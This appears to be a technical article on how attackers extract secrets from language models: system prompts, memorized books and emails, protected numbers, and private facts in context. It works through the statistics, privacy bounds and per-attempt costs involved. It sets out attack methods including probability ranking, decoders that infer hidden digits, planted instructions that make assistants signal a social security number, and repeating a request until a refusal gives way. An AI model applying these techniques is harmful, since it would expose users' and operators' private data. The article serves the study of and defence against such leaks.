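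A perfect success rate overstates what the attack recovered. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word, while 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. Many assistants would describe themselves that way whatever their system prompt contained. Agreement can also be much higher than accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's answers about its own prompt scored 0.87 for agreement, but when the researchers supplied a prompt and extracted it, the result had a similarity of only 0.60 to the original. This comparison is rough because the prompts were different. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one, however the researchers asked. The researchers acknowledge that, for models whose prompts are unknown, their score measures agreement and not accuracy.

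Even when the true prompt is known, it can be hard to judge how closely a guess matches it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction telling an agent to access the user's calendar. A candidate that told the agent to refuse scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, while a terse candidate with the right meaning scored 27. Zhang and colleagues used a version of the same measure to count correct guesses, so a guess could be counted as correct even with a crucial word reversed. The problem is worse for longer prompts, and some of the commercial prompts that Li and colleagues collected have 4,000 tokens or more. An older attack did steadily worse as prompts became longer and more structured.

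An attacker can partly check a candidate prompt by giving it to another copy of the model and seeing whether the copy responds like the real service. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to identify which of six models was behind each of 60 test services, and were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. But different prompts can produce similar behaviour, so a good match doesn't prove that the wording is right.

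### Ranking candidates by the model's own probabilities

An attacker who can see token probabilities doesn't have to wait for an answer to repeat. The 2021 GPT-2 study introduced a method that generates a great deal of text, then ranks it by how likely it is to be memorized. Carlini and colleagues generated their 600,000 samples in three equal sets. One set started from nothing, one used a very high temperature for the first 20 tokens to get more varied openings, and one started from snippets of web pages. They ranked each set by six scores and inspected 100 of the top 1,000 samples in each ranking. They searched the web for each candidate, and GPT-2's developers checked the candidates against the training data.

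The simplest score was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Most of the other scores compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. The table gives the number of memorized texts among the 100 candidates for three of the six scores.

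| Ranking score | No opening | High starting temperature | Web openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with a smaller GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with zlib compression | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Perplexity alone was a poor way to identify memorized text because GPT-2 also predicted dull text easily, such as a single repeated phrase. The program zlib compresses repetitive text very well, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib cannot shrink much is more likely to be memorized. A smaller GPT-2 memorizes less than a large one, so comparing their perplexities on a passage also helps identify memorized text.

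That study looked for any memorized text, whereas Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested the method on chosen targets. They gave the open model GPT-Neo 1.3B the openings of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 continuations of each and picked the top-ranked one. This continuation was correct for 50.8% of passages when ranked by plain probability and for 51.0% with the best of ten more elaborate scores. Generating more than about 20 candidates added little. Nearly half of the top-ranked candidates were wrong, even though the benchmark's designers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract.

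Ranking candidates by probability alone probably works better here than in the GPT-2 study, because here they all continue the same opening. In that study, a repeated phrase could outrank someone's address even though the two were unrelated.

The attacker also has to decide whether to believe the top candidate. On the same passages, a cut-off that accepted only 5% of the wrong candidates accepted at most about 41% of the right ones. The results were better for phone numbers in emails that the researchers had used to fine-tune two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct number than to a randomly chosen incorrect one about 91% of the time.

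Attackers who see only text can't use these scores directly, but they can roughly estimate an answer's probability by counting how often it repeats.

### Leaks and lucky guesses

A secret can also appear in an answer by chance. A hundred different random guesses at a four-digit PIN have a 1% chance of including it, even if the model has never seen the PIN. Each guess has a 0.01% chance of being right, so a tester who measures that success rate has found no sign of a leak. A hundred guesses at a nine-digit number have only a one in ten million chance of including it, so even one match would be hard to attribute to chance.

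A model's real guesses are less random than this. If a model tends to make up the codes that people often choose, it will match some people's PINs far more often than 0.01% of the time without having memorized them.

With longer text, the main concern is that a model may predict an unfamiliar passage because it is formulaic. Hayes and colleagues tested this by trying to extract 10,000 emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training, taken from a 2007 collection used in spam research. At a required probability of 0.9, 0.3% of the unseen emails counted as extractable after 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails from the training data. At a required probability of 0.1, the figures were below 1% and above 5%. If the two collections are equally predictable, chance and predictability explain only about a fifteenth of the 4.4%, but they may not be, because spam and office email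 are written differently.

Cooper and colleagues describe earlier controls of this kind, including the one by Hayes and colleagues, as informal checks because they don't set a threshold for deciding which passages count as memorized. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of the open model OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from after it, chosen in the same way. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only supposedly unseen passage the model reproduced turned out to have been in the training data.

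To set a cut-off, they calculate the probability that the model generates each passage, then compare each candidate with N unseen passages using

(1 + number of unseen passages at least as probable as the candidate) / (N + 1)

A candidate counts as memorized only if its p-value is no higher than the researcher's chosen false-alarm rate. With 5,000 unseen passages, the lowest false-alarm rate the test can guarantee is one in 5,001, or about 0.02%.

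The probability a continuation needs to count as memorized depends heavily on its length. In the Wikipedia tests, a 10-token continuation needed a probability of about 95%, while a 50-token continuation needed only about one in 112,000. A long passage that the model produces once in 100,000 attempts can therefore be better evidence of memorization than a short phrase it produces nine times in ten.

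Cooper and colleagues use this to answer the objection that a model will eventually produce any text by luck. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they set the cut-off for Llama 3.1 70B using a later book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel were more probable than anything in the later book that was not a quotation from older text. An attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract passages covering only 12.3% of the novel.

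## When each answer leaks only a little

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret from answers that never contain it. If a private fact slightly changes how a model responds to ordinary requests, one answer provides almost no evidence of the fact, but a hundred together may provide strong evidence.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a user's private notes mention a certain illness. A harmless feature, such as a remark about sleep, appears in 60% of the assistant's answers if the notes mention the illness and in 40% if they don't. If both possibilities are equally likely at first, a guess based on one answer is right 60% of the time. To do better, the attacker has to combine answers, most simply by counting how many have the feature and going with the majority. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't give the accuracy of this combined guess. With p = 60% and n = 5, it gives 99%, which is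 the chance that at least one of five separate guesses is right, and the attacker wouldn't know which one.

| Answers | Majority vote is right | At least one guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% |
| 25 | 85% | practically 100% |
| 101 | 98% | practically 100% |

Over 25 answers, the feature appears 15 times on average if the notes mention the illness and 10 times if they don't, and chance typically moves the count by two or three. Over 101 answers, the averages are about 61 and 40, and chance typically moves the count by about five. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. A weaker signal therefore takes far more answers to detect. If the rates were 51% and 49%, a vote would need about 10,500 answers to be right 98% of the time.

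The vote works only if the model generates each answer anew. If the service stores its first answer and keeps returning it, 101 copies give the attacker no more information than one. The attacker also has to know how often the feature appears in each case, which usually means first experimenting on the same model with made-up notes.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Information theory measures evidence in bits. A yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely takes one bit to settle, and a secret with K equally likely values contains log₂ K bits. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, and a random nine-digit number has 29.9 bits.

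The leak from an answer is the amount by which it reduces the attacker's uncertainty, on average. If the attacker thinks a yes-or-no fact has probability p of being true, the uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the attacker is certain. In the example, one answer moves the attacker's estimate from 50% to either 60% or 40%, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.971 bits. Each answer on its own therefore leaks about 0.029 bits.

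If no answer leaks more than b bits, an attacker needs at least H/b answers to learn an H-bit secret for certain. A random four-digit code, at half a bit per answer, takes at least 27 answers. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) give the same ratio in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*. In their simulations of a company's assistant, an attacker found an n-bit key with about n yes-or-no questions more than 99% of the time, which is about as fast as one bit per answer allows.

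Most leaks take more than the minimum number of answers because the answers overlap. The illness is a one-bit fact, so at 0.029 bits per answer the minimum is 35 answers, but a majority vote over 35 answers is right only about 89% of the time. Much of the evidence in the later answers repeats what the attacker already had. A good series of yes-or-no questions avoids this because each question splits the remaining possibilities.

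### A formula for the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula that allows for a chance of error:

queries needed = log₂(1/error) / bits leaked per query

Halving how much each answer leaks doubles the number of queries the attack needs. Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, also only doubles it.

For a single yes-or-no fact, an attacker can need fewer answers than the minimum Kaneko and Baldwin present. At an error of 2%, their formula gives 194 answers for the illness example, but a majority vote over 101 answers is enough. An attacker who stops as soon as yes or no leads by ten needs only about 48 answers on average. Under standard theory, the minimum is (1 − h(error)) divided by the leak, which comes to 30 answers.

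For a secret with many possible values, the formula gives a true minimum that is much too low to be useful. For the four-digit code, at half a bit per query and an error of 10%, it gives seven queries. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version that accounts for the K possible values,

queries needed ≥ ((1 − error) × log₂ K − 1) / bits leaked per query

which gives 22 for the same code.

The experiments covered seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the researchers had made a model unlearn, with a limit of 2,000 queries. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the model's raw scores needed about 100, and those who saw its reasoning needed a few dozen. When the attack adapted each request to earlier replies, the number of queries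 needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Simple paraphrasing took far more queries and didn't follow this pattern. Making the sampling less random reduced the leak and raised the number of queries needed.

These query counts mostly measure how long an attacker waits for one revealing reply, not how faint evidence adds up, because an attack on a system prompt succeeded when the extracted text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The theory also assumes that queries are independent and typically leak the same amount. That assumption fails if the attacker learns from each refusal or the service starts blocking after suspicious requests. Kaneko and Baldwin also had to estimate the leak, which they did by training neural networks on replies from many attacks, using methods that tend to underestimate it.

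### Recovering a number the model never reveals

Fairoze and colleagues tested for faint leaks by telling each of eight commercial models to keep a random number private. All 160 direct requests for the number failed, but the models' answers to unrelated requests, such as requests for lists of random numbers, often revealed it. To infer the number from these answers, the researchers trained a small language model, called a decoder. They could train it because they had chosen the secret numbers and knew the correct guesses. An attacker could train a decoder the same way without any access to the victim, then use it on every user of that model.

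The attack recovered two-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro every time. With four-digit secrets, it recovered the full secret 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini, compared with 0.01% for a random guess. With eight-digit secrets, the best decoder got 41% of the digits right for Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. The first digit was the easiest to recover.

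Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to what they call suppression, in which a model that must protect a number avoids writing it even where it would be harmless. Suppose a model protects the number 42 and lists random two-digit numbers, choosing evenly among the 99 others. After one list of 20, about 82 values haven't appeared, so the absence of 42 means little. After ten lists, only about 13 other values are missing, and after 40, there is a 97% chance that 42 is the only one.

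Real models produce some numbers more often than others and don't avoid the secret completely, so the decoder has to learn each model's tendencies. In the two-digit tests, Opus 4.6 wrote the protected number 63% less often than chance, and GPT-5.4 69% less often. Models that avoided the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that hardly do, and the order among the leaky models is unclear.

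If suppression is the cause, a stricter instruction should make the secret easier to recover. It did for most of the leaky models. The table shows how often a decoder trained only with the standard instruction guessed a digit correctly when the instruction changed. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short sentence | Entry in a memory file |
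|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Each figure comes from only ten secrets, so small differences are not meaningful, but the drops for Opus and GPT-5.4 are large. Gemini avoided the number almost completely under every wording.

### Resistant models and the number of answers

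Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, resisted the attack. For secrets of four digits or more, the decoder's overall accuracy on these two models was no better than chance, and training it on more examples didn't help. On the leaky models, the decoder reached its full accuracy after training on 200 to 400 secrets.

The decoder recovered one-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast 99% of the time and from GPT-5.4 nano 37% of the time. In a separate test with requests that real users had sent to chatbots, the researchers deleted every digit from the answers before trying to recover a one-digit secret. They still recovered it up to 26% of the time with GPT-5.4 nano and 61% with Opus 4.6, using features such as the answers' length and meaning. When they shuffled the secrets as a check, accuracy fell to chance.

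The study only partly shows how accuracy depends on the number of answers. For the fixed requests, Fairoze and colleagues collected ten answers per secret for each type of request and published the result for the best-performing request and number of answers. This shows what a well-prepared attacker might achieve, but not how much a second or tenth answer adds. Picking the best of 18 request types and several decoders also makes the results look somewhat better than an attacker should expect.

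The 82% result came from a different procedure, which used one new answer per digit and adapted each request to the digits already guessed. A four-digit code therefore took four answers. By the bound for secrets with many values, these answers must have leaked at least 2.5 bits each on average. That is far more than 0.029 bits, partly because each answer contained many numbers. Compared with fixed requests, adapted requests raised exact recovery from 44% to 82% for Opus but lowered it from 44% to 23% for Gemini. The drop may be partly because one wrong digit misdirects all the later requests.

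### What the attacker has to know

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the secret's length, because the decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The length is easy to know for a bank PIN or a social security number but harder for a password. The attack also assumes that the operator has marked the value as secret, for example with an instruction that names it. A general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid.

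To test the second assumption, the researchers put several numbers of the same length in the context and protected only one. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models, and the unprotected numbers only at about the chance rate. Its success also depended on where the secret was. When the instruction plainly named a two-digit secret, with few other numbers around, the decoder recovered it exactly 38% of the time for Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the secret was one line in a memory file, among many other numbers, the rates were 3%, 1% and 60%.

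These rates are lower than the 100% in the main two-digit tests partly because the decoder had never seen the test secrets in training. An attacker can easily train on all 100 two-digit numbers, so 100% is realistic for codes that short. For four-digit secrets in a crowded memory file, exact recovery was about 0.3% for Opus and 1.2% for Gemini. Those rates are 30 and 115 times chance, which shows that information is leaking, but an attacker would rarely get the whole code. The 82% rate is for a secret that was almost alone in the context, under an explicit instruction.

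Fairoze and colleagues also looked for traces of personal facts in the emails Opus 4.6 wrote for one invented user. They used a trained classifier to predict whether a given fact was in the model's context. It flagged 64% of the facts that were there and 32% of those that weren't. If each fact is equally likely to be present or absent, one such prediction provides about 0.07 bits of information. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the classifier detected 14% of the facts that were present, compared with 8% for an ordinary judge that checked only for explicit mentions. In one case, it correctly inferred that the context mentioned two books about adoption, although the email was about productivity at work and never referred to them. The classifier can only test for facts the attacker already has in mind.

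In an active version of the attack, planted instructions made assistants signal a nine-digit social security number through a harmless-looking feature of their answers. The researchers recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Secret words and hidden prompts

Words can leak in the same way. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a story whose secret was "lighthouse", for example, had an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A second copy of the model was then given a word and two stories, and chose the story that went with the word. It was right 78% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 79% for Llama 4, compared with 50% by chance.

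Telling the models to avoid every association with the word made their stories so unrelated to it that the reader usually chose the wrong story. With GPT-5.4, the reader was right only 8.8% of the time, so an attacker who knows about this tendency can reverse the choice and be right 91% of the time. A choice that is wrong 91% of the time carries about twice as much information, in bits, as one that is right 79% of the time.

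Comparing several answers can reveal even more. When told to hide its secret word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. But the story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read the other stories could have found the secret by elimination.

More stories don't always help, though. Under the ordinary instruction, GPT-5.4's reader was right every time for "entropy" and never for "bracket". For a word like "bracket", a majority vote over more stories only makes the wrong choice more certain, unless the attacker already knows which words mislead the reader.

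Short jokes leaked nothing because the models kept repeating the same few. Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke for 11 of the 15 secrets. An answer can carry information about a secret only if it varies with the secret, so open-ended writing leaks more than a stock reply. Holtzman and West tested only single words and creative writing, and the effect may be weaker for business documents.

Hidden system prompts also affect every answer, and an attacker can try to rebuild them from normal use. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tested several ways of doing this on Llama 2, an older open model, with eight ordinary answers per prompt. An earlier method that needs only the text of the answers produced prompts very close in meaning to the originals (average similarity 0.91), but none of its 500 attempts matched the exact wording. Access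 to token probabilities helps, and more of them help further. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved the recovery of hidden prompts by 5 to 27 percentage points by using the probabilities from 32 output tokens instead of 16.

### Different runs reveal different facts

A user's whole profile can leak in a similar way, even when each answer states only one or two private facts. In the CIMemories tests, Mireshghallah and colleagues used profiles that averaged 147 facts and about 45 tasks each. GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the sensitive facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% after five runs of each of those 40.

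The usual formula applies to each fact separately, and Mireshghallah and colleagues use it that way. Different runs reveal different facts, so someone who collects all the messages can learn a good part of the profile even if each message reveals little. For example, a landlord who receives one message learns less than a company that handles the assistant's outgoing mail.

The benchmark probably understates the leakage, because its automatic judge counts a fact only if the message states it explicitly and in full. It therefore misses hints and omissions of the kind that Fairoze and colleagues studied. However, the benchmark used only ten profiles, all synthetic, and another model labeled which facts were inappropriate for each task.

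Over five runs, the share of facts leaked ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for the open model Qwen-3 32B. But GPT-4o also included only 44% of the facts that its tasks required, the lowest share of any model. Stricter privacy instructions similarly made GPT-5 share less of everything, including the required facts. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering worked better in a test, reducing leaks with almost no loss of required facts.

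Training may help more. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, its training method kept the share of facts a small Qwen model revealed over five runs below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. Comparisons of this kind are hard to check because, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), much of the released CIMemories data lacks the labels needed to reproduce the results.

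### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation, which makes it possible to bound a leak without knowing how the attacker will proceed. A training method is differentially private if, for every record and every possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stronger. Developers usually achieve it by limiting how far each training example can change the model and adding random noise during training. Practical methods also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, on the right-hand side, which the following examples leave out.

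The guarantee covers any number of later queries, however they are worded. Once training is over, everything the attacker does with the model is post-processing, meaning further computation that doesn't access the training data again. Post-processing can't increase ε.

More queries give the attacker more chances to guess the secret, and the guarantee limits how much training can raise the odds of success. Suppose a random nine-digit number appears in a single training record. A model trained without the record could only guess, so if each attempt produces one nine-digit number, the probability that n attempts include the right one is at most n in a billion. Training on the record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε. When ε is 8, the factor is about 2,981, and the bound is 0.03% after 100 attempts, 3% after 10,000, and 50% after about 168,000.

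| ε | Attempts before the bound reaches 50%, nine-digit number | Same, four-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 million | about 1,840 |
| 3 | 25 million | about 250 |
| 8 | 168,000 | 2 |

These are worst cases, and a real attack might need far more attempts or never succeed. But the table shows that the same guarantee can protect a long secret well and a short one hardly at all. If an attacker already knows the first five digits of a nine-digit number, the second column applies, because only four digits remain unknown.

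Duplicates weaken the guarantee too. If the number appears in two records, the bound uses 2ε instead of ε. At ε = 8, this lowers the bound from 168,000 attempts to 56. Developers can avoid this by treating all of one person's records as a single unit, but that requires more noise and doesn't help if other people's records contain the number.

Balashov and colleagues report that private training made their simulated model repeat much less memorized text but also made it less useful. (The number of queries an attacker needs shrinks exponentially as ε increases, not grows, as they write. Each increase of 1 in ε divides the number of attempts in the table by about 2.7.) Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because a model that can hardly depend on any single record can't reliably learn a fact that appears in only one, even if the fact is harmless and useful. The noise also lowers accuracy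 in general, and limiting the effect of each example separately makes training slower and more expensive.

### Noise in each answer, and secrets in the context

An operator can instead leave the model unchanged and add noise to its answers, but this protection weakens as the answers accumulate. The answers in the illness example are already noisy in this way. A feature that appears 60% of the time in one case and 40% in the other satisfies differential privacy with ε of about 0.41, because 60/40 is 1.5, or e^0.41. That is a strong guarantee for one answer. But with fresh noise each time, the values of ε add up across answers. After 25 answers, the total is about 10, and a majority vote is right 85% of the time. After 101 answers, the total is about 41, too high to offer any practical guarantee, and the vote is right 98% of the time.

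Adding the ε values of all the answers gives a safe upper limit on the total leakage, and more careful accounting can give a lower one. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, addition gives 10 after 100 answers, while a standard refinement gives about 6.3 but with a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails. The total still grows with every answer. To keep it fixed, the operator has to decide in advance how many answers to allow and add enough noise for all of them, which makes each answer less useful.

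Private training avoids this accumulation because it uses the protected data only once. For the same reason, it can't protect a secret in the context. A password in a user's notes reaches the model after training, and the model processes it again for every answer. A model trained with a very small ε could still repeat that password on the first request.

To protect a secret in its context against faint leaks, a model must be almost equally likely to give any particular answer whatever the secret is. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that developers could train for this when the possible values are few and well defined, for example by teaching a model to write a protected number exactly as often as any other. They know of no clear way to do this for secrets in ordinary language, where nobody can list all the possible values.

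## What attempts cost and when it pays to stop

How long an attacker should keep trying depends on the secret's value to them (V), the cost of each attempt (c) and the probability that an attempt succeeds (p). The cost includes tokens, time and checking the answer. An attempt gains pV on average, so it is worth making whenever pV exceeds c, leaving aside the risk that the service blocks the attacker.

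If the attacker knows p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, past failures shouldn't affect the decision to continue, because that money is already spent. An attacker should continue until the secret is extracted if pV exceeds c, where V is the secret's value and c is the cost of an attempt. Extraction then costs c/p on average. For a secret worth $50 and attempts at one cent each, the break-even success rate is c/V, or 0.02%. At a rate of 1%, the secret costs $1 on average. At 0.01%, it costs $100 on average, which is more than it is worth, so the attacker shouldn't start.

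Checking the answers can cost more than the tokens. Paying someone $20 an hour to spend 30 seconds on each answer adds about 17 cents per attempt, which raises the break-even rate from 0.02% to 0.35%. But software can discard obvious refusals, so a person may need to read only the plausible answers.

### Stopping when the success rate is unknown

An attacker who doesn't know p has to lower their estimate of it after every failure. Suppose the attacker's initial beliefs about p follow a Beta distribution, the curve used earlier for rates that vary between targets. Multiplying the Beta density by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n failures in a row, gives another Beta density, with β + n in place of β. After n failures, the expected success rate is therefore

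α / (α + β + n)

The attacker stops when V times this rate falls to c, which happens once

n ≥ αV/c − α − β

With α = 0.4, β = 4, V = $50 and c = $0.01, the right-hand side is 2,000 − 4.4, so the attacker gives up after 1,996 failures. The attacker only has to consider the next attempt when deciding whether to stop. Any later attempt would follow another failure, which lowers the expected success rate, so if the next attempt isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

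| Cost per attempt | Failures before stopping | Chance of success by then | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1,996 | 92% | $2.64 |
| $0.10 | 196 | 80% | $6.18 |
| $1.00 | 16 | 49% | $10.91 |

If each attempt costs ten times as much, the attacker stops after a tenth as many attempts, but the chance of success falls only from 92% to 80%, because most secrets that leak at all leak early. To keep this attacker from starting, an attempt would have to cost at least $4.55, which is V times the initial expected rate of 9.1%.

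When attempts are cheap, the most the attacker will lose barely depends on the price of each one. That maximum loss is the stopping point times c, which is roughly αV, here 40% of the secret's value, or $20. At a lower price, the attacker makes more attempts before stopping but still spends at most about $20.

The stopping point depends heavily on the attacker's initial beliefs. With a Beta distribution, the attacker never concludes that the secret cannot leak. If the attacker instead assumes that half of all secrets cannot leak and the rest follow the same Beta distribution, each failure also makes it more likely that this secret cannot leak. The attacker should then stop after about 290 failures instead of 1,996.

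### What researchers have paid

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues could send GPT-4 all 105 of their requests to reveal one system prompt for less than $1, or under a cent per request.

Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on ChatGPT queries in 2023, or about two cents per memorized passage extracted. They made a large number of queries, none of which targeted a chosen passage. They decided against generating a billion tokens from a related OpenAI model because it would have cost $2,000.

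Ahmed and colleagues published what they paid in August and September 2025 to continue each book once a model had begun to reproduce it. For the first Harry Potter book, the figures were:

| Model | Cost of continuing | Share of book recovered | Cost per 1% of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $1.37 | 4.0% | $0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $2.44 | 76.8% | $0.03 |
| Grok 3 | $8.16 | 70.3% | $0.12 |
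| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $119.97 | 95.8% | $1.25 |

These sums paid for long output rather than repeated attempts. Each request to continue included the text so far, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed about 29 million input tokens to produce 118,000 output tokens. The bill also seems to include a surcharge for long contexts. GPT-4.1 was cheap mainly because it soon refused to continue.

Spending more did not reliably recover more text. Continuing *Beloved* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $189.20, the most of any run, and recovered 2% of the novel. The model kept generating text, but most of it was not in the book, and an attacker without a copy to compare it with might not have known to stop.

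Ahmed and colleagues give no dollar figure for the initial repeated attempts but call them very cheap up to their limit of 10,000. GPT-4.1 cost $8 per million output tokens and its answers were limited to 1,000 tokens, so the 5,179 attempts on Harry Potter cost at most about $41 in output, plus a little for input. Refusals are usually much shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the real cost was probably a small fraction of that.

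Every book had the same limit of 10,000 attempts, regardless of how valuable a success would be. For *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4.1 complied on attempt 9,949 and then produced 108 words of the book.

The cost of a successful run also excludes the money spent learning how to do it. Gemini's Harry Potter run cost $2.44, but all the continuation runs on that book, including those that tested different settings, cost $171.26. An attacker who copies a published method avoids most of this expense.

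Few people would pay $119.97 for a slightly inaccurate copy of a novel they could buy in a shop, but the same text can be worth far more as evidence. OpenAI attributes 250 million prompts to the publishers' experts in the New York Times case. At a cent each, these would cost $2.5 million, a plausible expense in a major lawsuit but far too much to pay to read the news.

### Ten thousand attempts at current prices

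The costs in the table are based on a short attempt that uses 200 input tokens and 200 output tokens. The prices are the standard ones in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and the price list OpenAI published in September 2026, before it released GPT-6.2.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
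|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $10 / $50 | $12.00 | $120.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $8 / $40 | $9.60 | $96.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | $4 / $20 | $4.80 | $48.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $0.35 | $3.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna (September) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.12 | $1.20 |

A short attempt costs about a cent on a leading model, roughly what Zhang and colleagues paid in 2023, and about a hundredth of that on the cheapest model in the table. Prices can also rise, as Gemini 4 Argon's did when its half-price introductory offer ended at the end of November.

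Reasoning can make attempts much more expensive, because providers charge for the tokens a model writes while it reasons. Google, for example, bills them as output. If Fable 5.2 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 200-token answer, an attempt would cost about nine cents and 10,000 attempts about $900. Long inputs also raise the cost, but repeating one is much cheaper than sending a new one each time. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input that its servers have already stored, a fortieth of the normal price, so a stored 10,000-token document costs a fifth of a cent per attempt instead of eight cents.

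Attackers don't always pay these prices. Google has a free tier for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a subscriber to a chat product usually pays a flat fee. In an attack on another company's chatbot, that company pays for the tokens. In these cases, each attempt mostly takes the attacker's time, plus whatever is needed to get around usage limits.

Price is therefore a weak defence for valuable secrets. At one cent per attempt, a password that gives access to $10,000 is worth pursuing at any known success rate above one in a million. If the rate is 0.01%, the attack stays profitable until an attempt costs more than $1. That is about a hundred times the price of a short request to a leading model, and ordinary customers would have to pay it too. Cutting the success rate a hundredfold would reduce the attacker's incentive just as much without charging customers more. Price works better as a defence for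 less valuable secrets. At one cent per attempt, a system prompt worth $5 to a copycat is not worth pursuing unless the success rate is above 0.2%.

### One at a time or all at once

An attacker can make attempts sequentially, checking each answer before sending the next request, or in parallel, sending many requests together. Both methods have the same chance of success for the same number of independent attempts, but a sequential attacker can stop as soon as the secret appears, which saves the remaining requests.

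If p is 1%, a 95% chance of success takes up to 299 attempts. The parallel attacker pays for all of them. The sequential attacker makes

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

attempts on average, which comes to about 95. At ten seconds each, these take around 16 minutes on average and 50 at most, while the parallel attacker could have all the answers in ten seconds. Paying three times as much for speed makes sense if the secret will soon expire, as a one-time login code does, or if the operator might fix the weakness.

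Providers also offer discounts to customers who can wait. The cheaper tiers on OpenAI's September list are half the standard price. On a newer OpenAI list, the discount for eligible background requests is 30% with a two-hour window and 40% with an eight-hour window. Even at half price, 299 parallel attempts cost about as much as 150 standard ones, which is more than the sequential average of 95.

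An attacker who sends requests in parallel needs a different stopping rule because they have to choose the number in advance. The last request in a batch helps only if all the others fail, so its value is V times the chance that they all fail times the expected success rate after those failures. In the $50 example, this value falls to one cent, the price of a request, at about 330 requests. A batch of that size costs $3.28 and succeeds 83% of the time. An attacker who sends requests one at a time can make up to 1,996, succeeds 92% of the time and spends $2.64 on average. Sending small batches and stopping after the first that contains the secret gives results between these two.

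Sequential attempts have another advantage when success depends on the wording. The attacker can drop phrasings that keep failing, while a parallel attacker has to decide how to divide the requests among phrasings before seeing any answers.

### One particular secret or any of thousands

An attacker who needs a particular person's password has to keep working on it or give up. Success takes much less effort if any password will do, because the attacker can leave a difficult target for an easier one.

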